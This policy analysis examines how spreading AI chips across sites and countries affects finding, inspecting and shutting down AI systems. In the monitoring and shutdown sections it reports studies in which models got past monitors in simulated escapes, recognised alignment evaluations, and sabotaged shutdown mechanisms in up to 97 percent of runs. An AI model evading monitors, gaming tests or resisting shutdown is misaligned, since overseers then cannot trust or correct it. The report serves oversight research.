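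The rule is only weeks old, so its effects are not yet known. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) warns that Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese demand could be in trouble. Their tenants have no equally good alternative, because the Chinese chips that Garcia Herrero compares perform 55 to 75 percent below Nvidia's H100, and the license requirement applies to data centers anywhere in the world, which could include ByteDance's in Finland. American cloud companies might take over the empty space, since the rule exempts them from the license requirement for chips sent to these countries. The chips would then stay in Malaysia under different operators, and a measure of concentration by host state would not change.

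Data centers in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023. Southeast Asian banks are the largest known group of lenders, with 31 percent. If Chinese tenants leave, several banks could take losses at once, even if none had lent too much to any one data center.

### Training one model at several sites

Relocation is easier if an operator can divide one training run among several places. In distributed training, data centers far apart train a single model under one coordinating organization. Communication is the difficulty, because in ordinary training, groups of chips process different batches of data and after every step combine the changes they have calculated for the model's weights.

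For a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, each exchange transfers about 2 terabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second connection carries 50 gigabytes per second, so the exchange takes 40 seconds. If the computing in each step takes 10 seconds, the chips are idle four fifths of the time.

The main remedy is to communicate less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then the sites combine their changes and all continue from the resulting weights. If they do this every 500 steps, the chips in the example work for 5,000 seconds and wait for 40, which is less than 1 percent of their time. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this approach in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo. Eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than usual and produced a model about as good as one from ordinary training.

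Every site needs enough chips to hold and train a full copy of the model. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and combining them loses some of what each has learned. Both problems tend to get worse with more sites or longer gaps between exchanges, so the run may need more computing to reach the same quality. A site with older chips can also delay the others unless the operator gives it less work.

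The DiLoCo tests used models with at most 400 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion weights on three continents, but with only about a hundred chips at a time. Operators have trained much larger models across sites with fast connections. In 2023 Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models in several data centers linked by its own network. Dividing a large run among sites is therefore practical for a company with such a network, but the evidence that training works over slow connections between continents comes from much smaller runs.

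Capping the chips in each country therefore doesn't limit the size of a training run. An operator with 70,000 chips in each of three countries and 40,000 in a fourth could in principle use all 250,000 to train one model, with some loss of efficiency. The 2025 rule addressed this with a separate restriction on frontier training, and the November 2026 rule addresses it for Chinese customers by counting linked data centers together.

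Distributed training also makes a cap easier to comply with. Few countries can supply a gigawatt in one place, but many more can supply 100 MW, so an operator that can split training across ten sites loses less when a cap rules out its first choice. It also has less reason to build a single enormous campus. The compute is then spread across more sites in more countries, and each site holds a recent copy of the weights, which makes theft more likely and shutdown harder.

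## Finding and inspecting data centers: few sites against many

To monitor AI compute, an authority has to locate each site, count its chips, and learn who uses them and what they are running. Satellite images help locate sites, but the other tasks depend heavily on the operator's records and the host state's permission. Chips spread over more sites are harder to find and count, and if those sites are in more states, more governments can refuse to cooperate.

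### Locating a site

Some of the most specific estimates of how easy data centers are to find come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty for such a halt and rates the methods countries could use to check on one another. Another MIRI paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. The other power figures below are scaled down from that estimate.

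| H100-equivalents at the site | How easy to find | Power draw with H100s | Do satellite images help? | Does power monitoring help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 130 MW | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 13 MW | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 1.3 MW | Somewhat | No |
| Below 100 | Possibly quite difficult | Below 0.13 MW | No | No |

These are judgments, not measured detection rates, and they come from people whose proposed treaty would work only if inspectors could find the chips. But MIRI's Scher and Thiergart are not optimistic about small sites. They think a government could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would use about 6 MW, the same as 5,500 American homes.

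Satellite images easily show a large building with a substation and heavy cooling, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the images can distinguish an AI data center from an ordinary one. That leaves many possible sites, since a 2023 estimate put the number of data centers with more than 10 MW of capacity at about 500 worldwide. In 2024, more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to work other than AI.

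Electricity records show how much power a site uses, which in Malaysia is far less than developers have approval for. Even an accurate meter reading leaves a wide range of possible computing power. At the DayOne campus in Johor, a reading of 100 MW would have meant about 68,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and would mean about 123,000 now.

As chips become more efficient, a site with a given amount of compute also gets harder to find. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, the power needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 130 MW to about 32 MW in three years. MIRI's size categories will therefore overstate how easy sites are to find unless someone updates them.

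The sites that Epoch AI tracks hold less than half of the world's AI compute, so a complete public map may not exist. The other sites aren't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI may not have studied them yet, and an intelligence agency has more resources to find them.

For smaller sites, the best evidence may come from the chips' sales records. Because so few companies make advanced chips, Scher and colleagues rate supply chain tracking as very useful for international checks even on clusters of 16 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also predicts that if developers spread training over many small clusters, satellite searches would become less effective, but whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip would remain useful. Sales records work less well for smuggled chips, of which China has many.

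Spreading data centers across more countries hardly affects a satellite search, because nobody needs a country's permission to photograph it from orbit. But each country controls its own electricity and customs records, so an analyst who wants them from ten countries may need ten agreements.

### Counting the chips

Analysts can estimate the number of chips at a site from outside, but an exact count requires someone inside the building. An inspector can check the operator's list of serial numbers against the machines and the manufacturer's sales records. Scher and Thiergart also suggest comparing a site's power draw with what its declared chips should use. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s and the site draws 20 MW instead of 13, the inspector should ask what is using the other 7 MW. This check is much less reliable at a site that mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary computers.

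Between visits, cameras and seals can show whether anyone has moved or altered the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses this approach, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. This equipment makes it easier to monitor many sites, though someone still has to install it at each one and investigate when a camera fails.

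Inspectors need the operator's cooperation and normally the host state's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites as a precedent an arms control treaty that allowed a limited number of highly structured inspections to count specific hardware. A government might accept a chip count on similar terms more readily than a search of the operator's data. It is least likely to accept a count at a military site, so Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers out of sensitive military facilities.

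### Learning who uses the chips

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, already know much about their customers because they have to bill them. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) lists the number and type of chips a customer uses, when the customer uses them, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds power draw and how the chips are connected. A provider can learn all this without reading the customer's code or data.

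The number of sites matters much less when the provider cooperates. A company with 1,000 data centers keeps central accounts, so an authority can get a list of large customers at all of them from one source. It would have more trouble with 100 data centers run by 100 companies, even with fewer buildings to visit. Because five companies own most of the world's AI compute, a few sets of records could cover much of it, however widely those companies scatter their chips. This advantage would largely survive a cap that led them to build in more countries, but not one that moved compute to many small local operators.

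Central records have gaps, however. A customer can rent from several providers, each of which sees only part of the total, much as each of Archegos's banks saw only its own loans. Someone has to add up the parts, but Ansari notes that billing data don't track customers across providers or cover chips that a company runs on its own premises. The company that owns the chips may also develop the model. Google, for example, does both, so its training records come from the company under scrutiny rather than an outside supplier.

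Foreign sites add legal problems. A provider may hold the records at its headquarters, but the host country's privacy law may restrict who can see them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose requiring cloud providers to keep records and verify customers' identities. They expect this to work only if many countries adopt it, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. The United States has taken a narrower step with its November 2026 rule, which bases access to chips partly on whom a data center serves.

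### Learning what the chips are running

Chips running inference for customers constantly exchange internet traffic with them, while chips in a training run mostly read data stored nearby. Providers can use such differences to classify jobs automatically, and Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model in cooperative settings. Researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers on jobs that customers try to disguise, and accuracy falls when a customer splits training among providers.

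Even 95 percent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are large training runs, and the classifier is wrong about 5 percent of each kind. It flags 95 of the training runs and 495 other jobs, so only about one flag in six is correct. The provider could dismiss most of the false alarms by checking how many chips each job used. Power readings alone would be less reliable, since a climate simulation can also use a lot of electricity for weeks. Ansari found no published false positive rate for detecting training from power readings.

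For a stronger check, the operator can save copies of the model during training, and a verifier can rerun short segments on trusted chips to see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method would take one to five years to develop, partly because both sides would have to trust the data center that does the rerunning. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. But if a training run uses ten sites, the verifier needs matching records from all ten, and a host state that withholds one set leaves a gap in the evidence.

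Inference is harder to check than training. A company that rents 50,000 chips for three months is easy to identify, whereas a deployed model may receive millions of small automated requests from users worldwide. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that 15 already had commercial technology behind them, but that none was adequate against a highly capable government that runs the model itself.

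### A million chips in 10, 100 or 1,000 sites

A hypothetical example helps to separate the cost of visiting sites from the difficulty of finding them. An operator has 1,000,000 H100s divided equally among 10, 100 or 1,000 sites. The example rests on these assumptions:

- Each chip, with its share of the server, draws 1.3 kilowatts, as MIRI's figure of 130 MW for 100,000 chips implies.
- Each declared site gets one inspection a year, which takes 10 working days for one inspector, plus one more day for every 1,000 chips. Both numbers are invented.
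- An inspector works 220 days a year.
- The chance of finding any one undeclared site within a year is 99 percent for 100,000 chips, 90 percent for 10,000 and 50 percent for 1,000. MIRI's judgments suggested this order, but the percentages are also invented.
- In the last two rows, the operator hides a tenth of its chips, in sites of the same size as the rest. Finding one hidden site does not help anyone find the others.

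| | 10 sites | 100 sites | 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per site | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Power per site | 130 MW | 13 MW | 1.3 MW |
| Inspector-days a year, if the operator declares every site | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| Full-time inspectors | 5 | 9 | 50 |
| Chance of finding at least one hidden site | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Chips still hidden after a year, on average | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

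Inspection takes 10 inspector-days per site, plus 1,000 inspector-days to count the chips, however the operator divides them among sites. Going from 10 sites to 100 therefore less than doubles the work. Beyond 100 sites, the fixed 10 days per site make up most of the total, and going from 100 to 1,000 sites multiplies the work by 5.5.

Even so, 50 inspectors is not many for an operator whose chips would have cost around $31 billion, at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give of about $500,000 for 16 chips. Permanent staff would be a bigger burden. Two resident inspectors at each site, as US commercial nuclear plants have, would mean 20 inspectors for 10 sites, 200 for 100 sites or 2,000 for 1,000 sites. Inspectors could also visit small sites at random. If 50 of the 1,000 sites had false records, visiting 100 at random would give a more than 99 percent chance of catching at least one.

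The last two rows show a tradeoff. Scattering the hidden chips makes it more likely that someone finds at least one site, which may be enough to show that the operator lied, but it also leaves more chips undiscovered. An authority that wants to deter cheating might be satisfied with the 1,000-site case, while one that needs to know where every chip is would much prefer 10 sites.

The result for small sites depends on the invented 50 percent chance of finding each one. If the chance of finding a given 1,000-chip site were only 1 percent, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 hidden sites would fall to 63 percent, and about 99,000 chips would remain hidden. The result also assumes that the chance of finding each site is independent of the others. But an informant who knew about all the hidden sites could expose them together, and a concealment method that worked at one site might work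 at all of them.

### More host states and more observers

A country cap like the American one would not force an operator to use small sites. An operator with a million chips could place 7 percent of them, or 70,000, at one site in a single country, and that site would draw about 91 MW and be easy to find. To place its full 250,000 chips outside the allied group, the operator would need four sites, each in a different country, and four are hardly harder to find than one. The cap would affect monitoring mainly because inspectors would need consent from four governments instead of one.

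Suppose each government independently has an 80 percent chance of letting inspectors in, another invented figure. If all 250,000 chips are in one country, the inspectors have an 80 percent chance of seeing all of them and a 20 percent chance of seeing none. If the chips are spread across four countries, the chance of seeing them all falls to 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, and the chance of seeing none falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. On average the inspectors see 200,000 chips either way, so whether spreading helps depends on whether an incomplete count or a total loss of access is worse.

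Another argument for having several host states doesn't depend on these odds. A government that owns the operator, or depends on it for tax revenue, may hide a site or tolerate what its own inspectors find. Scher and colleagues worry that a state could deliberately undermine its own search for chips, and that foreign intelligence agencies may learn little about work inside its military facilities. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield warn that regulators, governments and companies could all abuse centralized control of compute. If an operator has to report to four governments, it can't count on one government's silence to protect it, and a false statement about its owners or customers may come out when officials compare what they were told.

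This argument is sound but incomplete. Each of the four host states can normally inspect only the sites on its own territory, so it can still conceal what is there. Spreading the chips limits how many any one government can conceal. It also gives several governments information about what the sites share, such as the operator's finances and the model it runs, but this helps only if they exchange that information.

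Governments could admit foreign inspectors to get independent observers without spreading out the chips. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a country that suspected another of cheating could request a site inspection, as countries can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and China would also gather their own evidence instead of relying on a shared inspectorate. These inspection and monitoring rights would do more to expose a dishonest host state than moving some of its data centers elsewhere.

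### What a building does not reveal

An inspector could count every chip in a data center and still not know whether the model running there was deceiving its users. Scher and Thiergart point out that a model puts nearly the same load on the chips whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. Power meters and network sensors might show that a model is running, but they are unlikely to show the content of its answers.

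MIRI's *Summary* (2026) therefore treats what AI systems can do as a separate question from where the chips are and how people use them. How a system behaves in use is another separate question. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, studies the *monitorability* of AI systems. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The usual method is to have another AI model review the system's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works.

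Monitoring AI systems is getting more difficult. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

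The trend may well continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that as models get better at predicting text, they can do more reasoning without writing it down. The company measured monitorability with imperfect proxies, but it expects written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models improve.

A model tested under supervision may recognize the test. In 96 percent of cases in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behavior in front of inspectors is therefore weak evidence of how such a model behaves with customers.

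The number of sites has little to do with these problems. If every site runs the same weights and software, testers can study one copy and apply much of what they learn to the rest. To find out what the model has done in use, they need logs from all the sites, and an operator that keeps those logs in one place can supply them whether it has ten data centers or a thousand.

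## Shutting systems down: few sites against many

A data center's staff can turn off its chips quickly, but a lasting shutdown has to reach every place where a dangerous system is running or could restart. How hard that is depends on how many organizations have to cooperate and whether stopping some of the chips is enough.

### From a decision to a lasting stop

A shutdown begins when someone decides that a system is dangerous enough to stop, which often doesn't happen. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, used two language models to classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. The number of data centers makes little difference to the decision to stop a system, since evidence about one copy of a model usually applies to the others. The number of host states matters more, because officials in each may want to weigh the evidence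 for themselves.

Next, someone with legal authority orders the stop. A single order can cover twenty data centers if one company runs them all in one country, but if they belong to twenty companies in twenty countries, stopping them may take twenty orders under twenty different laws.

A company that controls its data centers centrally can stop the jobs at every site at once, so the number of sites hardly matters. If the company refuses, officials have to enter each building or cut off its electricity. Every extra site then takes more people and gives the company more time to move a copy of the model.

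Cutting off grid electricity does not immediately stop a data center, because data centers have batteries and generators. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025), a review by the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes a fault in July 2024 that made Virginia data centers switch to backup power. About 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid for hours. An authority that wants to stop the chips therefore has to disable the generators too, but a sudden loss of all power may destroy the logs that investigators need.

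Someone should also confirm that the system has stopped. A grid meter is weak evidence, because it reads zero whether the chips are off or running on a generator. A site that still draws power may have stopped the dangerous model and started a harmless one. Confirmation therefore requires operator records or an inspection at each site. European law makes companies notify one another and the authorities about dangerous systems, but Perez points out that nobody has to confirm that a system has stopped.

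The difficulty of preventing a restart depends mostly on how many copies of the model exist, because someone with one surviving copy can restart it on a small scale without a data center. An operator that ran the model at twenty sites has at least twenty copies to delete or lock away, plus any backups.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, are harder to stop than chatbots. One company may run the model while another runs the program that passes the model's instructions to email accounts, databases or machines. Perez counts six points where someone could interrupt such a system, from the model to the power supply, and none is enough alone. If the operator shuts down the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. Stopping only the program leaves the model available to everyone else. Neither step reverses a payment the agent has already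 made.

The means of stopping an agent also have to be out of its reach. In experiments that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. Those experiments used artificial situations, and the rate of resistance fell to about 16 percent in a more realistic test. Even that rate is too high for a shutdown method that depends on the model obeying.

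### The arithmetic of many sites

If a model serves customers from n sites, each of which can run it without the others, stopping it completely means stopping every site. If each site complies with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that they all stop is pⁿ. When p is 95 percent, that chance is 81 percent for four sites and 36 percent for twenty.

A training run that needs every site is much easier to stop, because stopping any one site ends the run. If each of n sites stops independently with probability q, the chance that at least one stops is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With four sites and a 30 percent chance at each, that is 76 percent.

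| Number of sites | All stop, at 95% each | At least one stops, at 30% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30% |
| 4 | 81% | 76% |
| 10 | 60% | 97% |
| 20 | 36% | Over 99.9% |

To have a 95 percent chance of stopping all twenty sites, an authority would need each site to have about a 99.7 percent chance of complying. That level of compliance would be difficult to get from twenty governments.

A partial stop may still be useful. If each of 20 sites independently has a 95 percent chance of stopping, an average of 19 will stop, and there is a 92 percent chance that no more than two keep running. If the danger comes from the amount of compute, as when a model carries out thousands of cyberattacks at once, stopping 90 percent of the chips may prevent most of the harm. But a complete stop is necessary if a single site could cause a catastrophe or restart the others.

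### When sites comply or refuse together

Governments' decisions are unlikely to be independent, because they see much of the same evidence and listen to the same allies. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the evidence convinces everyone. If it does, each host state has a 99 percent chance of complying, and if it doesn't, each has a 59 percent chance. Each state still has a 95 percent chance of complying overall, but the chance that all four comply is 88 percent, compared with 81 percent if they decided independently. For twenty states, it is 74 percent compared with 36 percent.

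Rivalry has the opposite effect. A government may keep its data centers running because others have closed theirs and customers need a new supplier. In the extreme case, no two states ever refuse at the same time. If each state refuses 5 percent of the time, this lowers the chance of a complete stop only slightly with four states, to 80 percent. With twenty states, there would always be exactly one holdout.

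Having a single operator changes the result more than either of these. If one company controls all twenty sites and has a 95 percent chance of obeying an order, the chance of a complete stop is 95 percent instead of 36 percent. If each site also has a 0.1 percent chance of failing to carry out the company's instruction, the chance of a complete stop is still 93 percent.

The drawback is that all twenty sites keep running if the company refuses. Independently run sites would almost never all do so. On average, one site keeps running in either case, but central control makes both complete success and complete failure more likely. It also creates a single off-switch that someone could abuse.

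A training run that needs four sites can be stopped by closing any one of them, but this is no advantage if a single operator controls them all. If only the operator can stop the run, and there is a 30 percent chance that it will, that chance stays the same however many sites there are. If four host states or other independent parties can each close one site, and each has a 30 percent chance of doing so, the chance that the run is stopped rises to 76 percent.

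An operator that has to use four countries because of a cap still controls its systems centrally. If the operator is willing to shut them down, the cap makes little difference unless a host government forbids the local staff to obey. If the operator refuses, inference becomes harder to stop because all four governments have to act, but a training run may become easier to stop because any one of them can take away part of its computing power.

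### Training runs that can lose a site

The 76 percent figure is too optimistic for many distributed training runs. When every site has a full copy of the model, the run can continue after losing a site. If a run on four equal sites has 90 days left, losing one site extends that to 120 days. If any three sites are enough to continue, at least two must stop to end the run. When each site has a 30 percent chance of stopping, the chance that at least two stop is only 35 percent.

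Even a successful stop leaves a recent copy of the weights at each site. The operator could resume training from any copy if it found enough chips elsewhere. One or two host states may be able to end the run, but all of them must cooperate to keep it from restarting.

Decentralized training, in which many parties contribute chips and no single organization coordinates them, might be even harder to stop. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that such a run might have no obvious point of intervention. In a true peer-to-peer network, anyone can join without permission. Participants check one another's work with cryptographic proofs and combine their changes to the model without a central server. When some drop out, the rest reorganize and continue, so an authority could not end the run by ordering one company to stop or closing one building.

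This is mostly a warning about the future. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that, as of July 2025, no training system was fully decentralized. The models trained over the internet had about 10 billion weights and did worse on tests than other models of similar size. The main decentralized training startups had raised about $145 million in total, enough to buy around 4,600 H100s at 2025 prices. But volunteers can pool a lot of hardware. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on people's home computers, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, although AI training needs far more communication between chips than protein simulation does.

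An authority might also defeat a large decentralized training run without reaching everyone. Suppose 10,000 people contribute equally to a run that would take 60 days, and 95 percent of them obey a ban. The other 500 can continue, but they would need 1,200 days, or more than three years, unless new contributors joined. Such a ban would do much less against a finished model that a few people can run.

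Open weights cause the same difficulty, because closing the developer's data centers leaves every downloaded copy in place. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model's weights does not give everyone its full capabilities, since running it at scale still takes expensive clusters that authorities can find. They are right about mass use, but some dangerous uses don't need a large cluster, as GLM 5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox showed.

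### The measures a coordinated halt would need

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that governments might use to halt dangerous AI work and rates how ready the technology behind each one is. All three authors work at MIRI, which favors such a halt. The paper rates a measure high if it faces no technical obstacles, medium if it needs significant work before real use, and low if it lacks even a working prototype.

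| Readiness | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers, restricting what chips do at a data center |
| Medium | 12 | Gathering compute in declared data centers, protecting weights from theft |
| Low | 8 | Chips that report their location or enforce limits on their use, controls on consumer chips |

Barnett and colleagues call the ratings preliminary, and a high rating doesn't mean that governments would agree to the measure. Inspecting a data center, for example, requires no new technology, but someone has to let the inspectors in. The ratings still show that a halt would be much easier with few sites, because most of the measures that work at known data centers are ready, while most of those that would control chips scattered in unknown places are not.

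For this reason, the researchers' measures include moving AI chips into a small number of secure, registered data centers. A cap on each country would still allow this, since every country could have one large registered site, but it would prevent governments from gathering most of the chips in one or two countries.

Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their authorization. This technology is low-rated, but it could reverse whether computing power is easier to shut down at few sites or many. An operator that ignored a shutdown order would lose the use of the chips in any country, unless it could defeat the lock. Most chips already in use would not have this feature.

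Barnett and colleagues think that in an emergency it would be fairly straightforward to shut down a system that runs only in data centers, but perhaps impossible to stop one that has spread to large numbers of personal computers. As last resorts, they suggest studying measures such as switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. These measures would do great damage themselves, which is a good reason to act while a system is still confined to a few sites.

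Another option is to stop making new AI chips. Only a few dozen advanced factories produce them, and rival governments could check from outside whether the factories were operating. Stopping production would limit future systems but leave existing ones running.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two of the same researchers, uses the term "Off Switch" for all the technical, legal and institutional arrangements needed to halt AI development on demand. Governments have made the least progress on the legal arrangements.

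### Who can order a stop

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop something in only seven. Three of the seven apply to an AI system in operation: the European Union's AI Act, a South Korean law on information services and Vietnam's AI law. None of the 40 covers the servers that run a system, the chips inside them or the power supply. The survey leaves out general laws, so a government might still use its police, planning or emergency powers to close a data center.

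| Government | Who can order what | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Commission can make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Covers the EU market and gives officials no control over the machines |
| South Korea | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown | Needs imminent danger to life or health, and the recipient can refuse for good cause |
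| Vietnam | State agencies can require a system's suspension or recall | Usually needs a serious incident |
| China | Regulators can suspend a generative AI service | Needs a refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances |
| United States | The Commerce Department ordered a stop to foreign access to two models in June 2026 | Rests on export law, and its legality is disputed |
| Texas | The grid operator can have utilities make large customers cut their grid demand | Needs a grid emergency, and customers may switch to generators |

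The European power has force because a company that disobeys can be fined 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. But only the people assigned to oversee the system by the organization using it may press the button, and no public authority can order them to do so. Korea's law is more direct, although letting every central agency order a shutdown could cause confusion about who should act.

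The United States has no AI law that authorizes officials to stop a running system. A bill introduced in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to be able to stop inference, end access and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps after certain incidents. Congress had not passed the bill by October. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers, and in some cases the operators of computing clusters, to be able to carry out a full shutdown.

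A Texas law meant to prevent blackouts can take data centers off the grid. Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025, covers customers that use at least 75 MW. According to the text published by the Texas Legislature, the grid operator must first use nearly all the emergency services it can buy on the market. It may then have utilities require these customers to reduce their demand or run on their own generators. Switching to generators helps prevent a blackout, but it would not stop a model, because the data center would still have power.

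White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, a law firm's guide, describes how the Texas utility commission applied the law in July 2026 to a planned 260 MW AI data center that wanted to share a grid connection with a wind farm. The commission required the data center to be able to leave the grid completely within 30 minutes of an emergency order, without compensation. The developers objected that sudden shutdowns could damage servers and lose data, but the commission treated this as a business risk they had accepted in return for a faster connection. Utility Dive reports that the order allows for physical disconnection if necessary.

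The equipment and procedures for disconnecting a large data center within half an hour would also be useful in an AI emergency, but using them that way would require a different law and control over the generators. The wider campus in this case has 933 MW of gas turbines under construction that are not connected to the grid, so an order to disconnect from the grid would not affect them.

### How far an order reaches

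The June 2026 order is the best test so far of how quickly a government can get an advanced model withdrawn. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter telling it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). It restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on July 1, after training a filter to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had alarmed the government.

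One letter was enough because one company controlled access to the models, wherever the chips were. This is the single-operator case from the calculation, and the company obeyed the order despite disagreeing with it. The order concerned access rather than computation, so it would not have stopped Anthropic's American staff from running the models. Anthropic also kept the weights. If it had already published them, the letter could not have withdrawn the models worldwide.

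The order's legal basis is uncertain. Export law covers the transfer of controlled technology to foreigners, but a customer who sends questions to a model on an American server does not receive its weights. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible but doubts that remote use counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises similar doubts about a license requirement on the models themselves. War on the Rocks reports that one of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. A company more willing to contest the order might have kept the models running while a court decided.

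Governments usually claim authority over what happens on their territory, and they can also claim it over their own companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much difference this makes, using public reports on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for about 5 percent of the total value, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

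These figures are rough because Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in 2024, used investment as a stand-in for computing power and could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the value. But the figures show that the American government could send orders to the operators of a large part of the world's foreign data centers without first asking the host states.

Operators might not obey a shutdown order. If Washington tells an American company to stop a model in Germany and the German government tells it to keep the model running for a hospital service, the local staff can't satisfy both. Germany could send police to the site, while Washington could punish the company's executives and its business in the United States. The company might stop the model everywhere except where the host state objected, which would leave a site running and the shutdown incomplete.

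How a cap affects American control over displaced chips depends on who runs them. If American companies move their own chips to several countries, the US government keeps its authority over those companies. If local companies build the new data centers instead, American orders become much less effective, though host states gain more control over what happens on their territory.

### Lost services and sudden drops in demand

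Stopping a system costs money and can endanger the people who rely on it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated revenue of nearly $200 million a month for a 100 MW data center, so each day of shutdown would cost the operator about $6.5 million. Customers could lose more if hospitals or utilities had no substitute. The vetoed California bill would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

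Having more places to stop a system also means more chances to stop it by mistake. If each of four host states has a 5 percent chance per year of wrongly closing a site that a training run needs, the run has a 19 percent chance per year of being interrupted unnecessarily. A mistaken closure does less harm to inference, because the other sites can take over some of the work.

Abruptly turning off a large data center can also disturb the electrical grid. Power stations must produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use. When a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the grid's frequency and voltage rise until operators reduce generation and adjust the network. Too large a rise can damage equipment or disconnect other customers.

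In the July 2024 event, a failed part on a Virginia transmission line caused six short voltage dips within 82 seconds. Many data centers were set to disconnect from the grid after about three dips in a minute, so about 1,500 MW of demand dropped off together. NERC found that frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to recover, while voltage rose to 7 percent above its standard level. Operators brought the voltage down without serious trouble.

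A larger event followed on July 22, 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region, a line fault caused data centers using 2,970 MW to disconnect. The resulting rise in voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4 percent. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, again without major harm, but the second wave shows how one group of data centers can cause others to disconnect.

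A million H100s draw about 1,300 MW, slightly less than the load Virginia lost in 2024. A grid of PJM's size could probably cope if they all stopped at once. Three million would draw about 3,900 MW, close to the size of the 2026 event. An operator with half an hour to shut down a million chips could reduce demand by about 43 MW a minute, which would give power stations time to adjust. NERC warns that reconnecting too quickly can also cause trouble, so a shutdown order should cover the restart.

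Grids can absorb a sudden shutdown more easily when the chips are spread among several large grids, but a country cap may push chips onto small ones. If five operators each put 70,000 H100s in the same country, the chips would draw about 455 MW in total. In a country that uses 5,000 MW, stopping them all at once would remove 9 percent of demand, more than twice the share that PJM lost in 2026.

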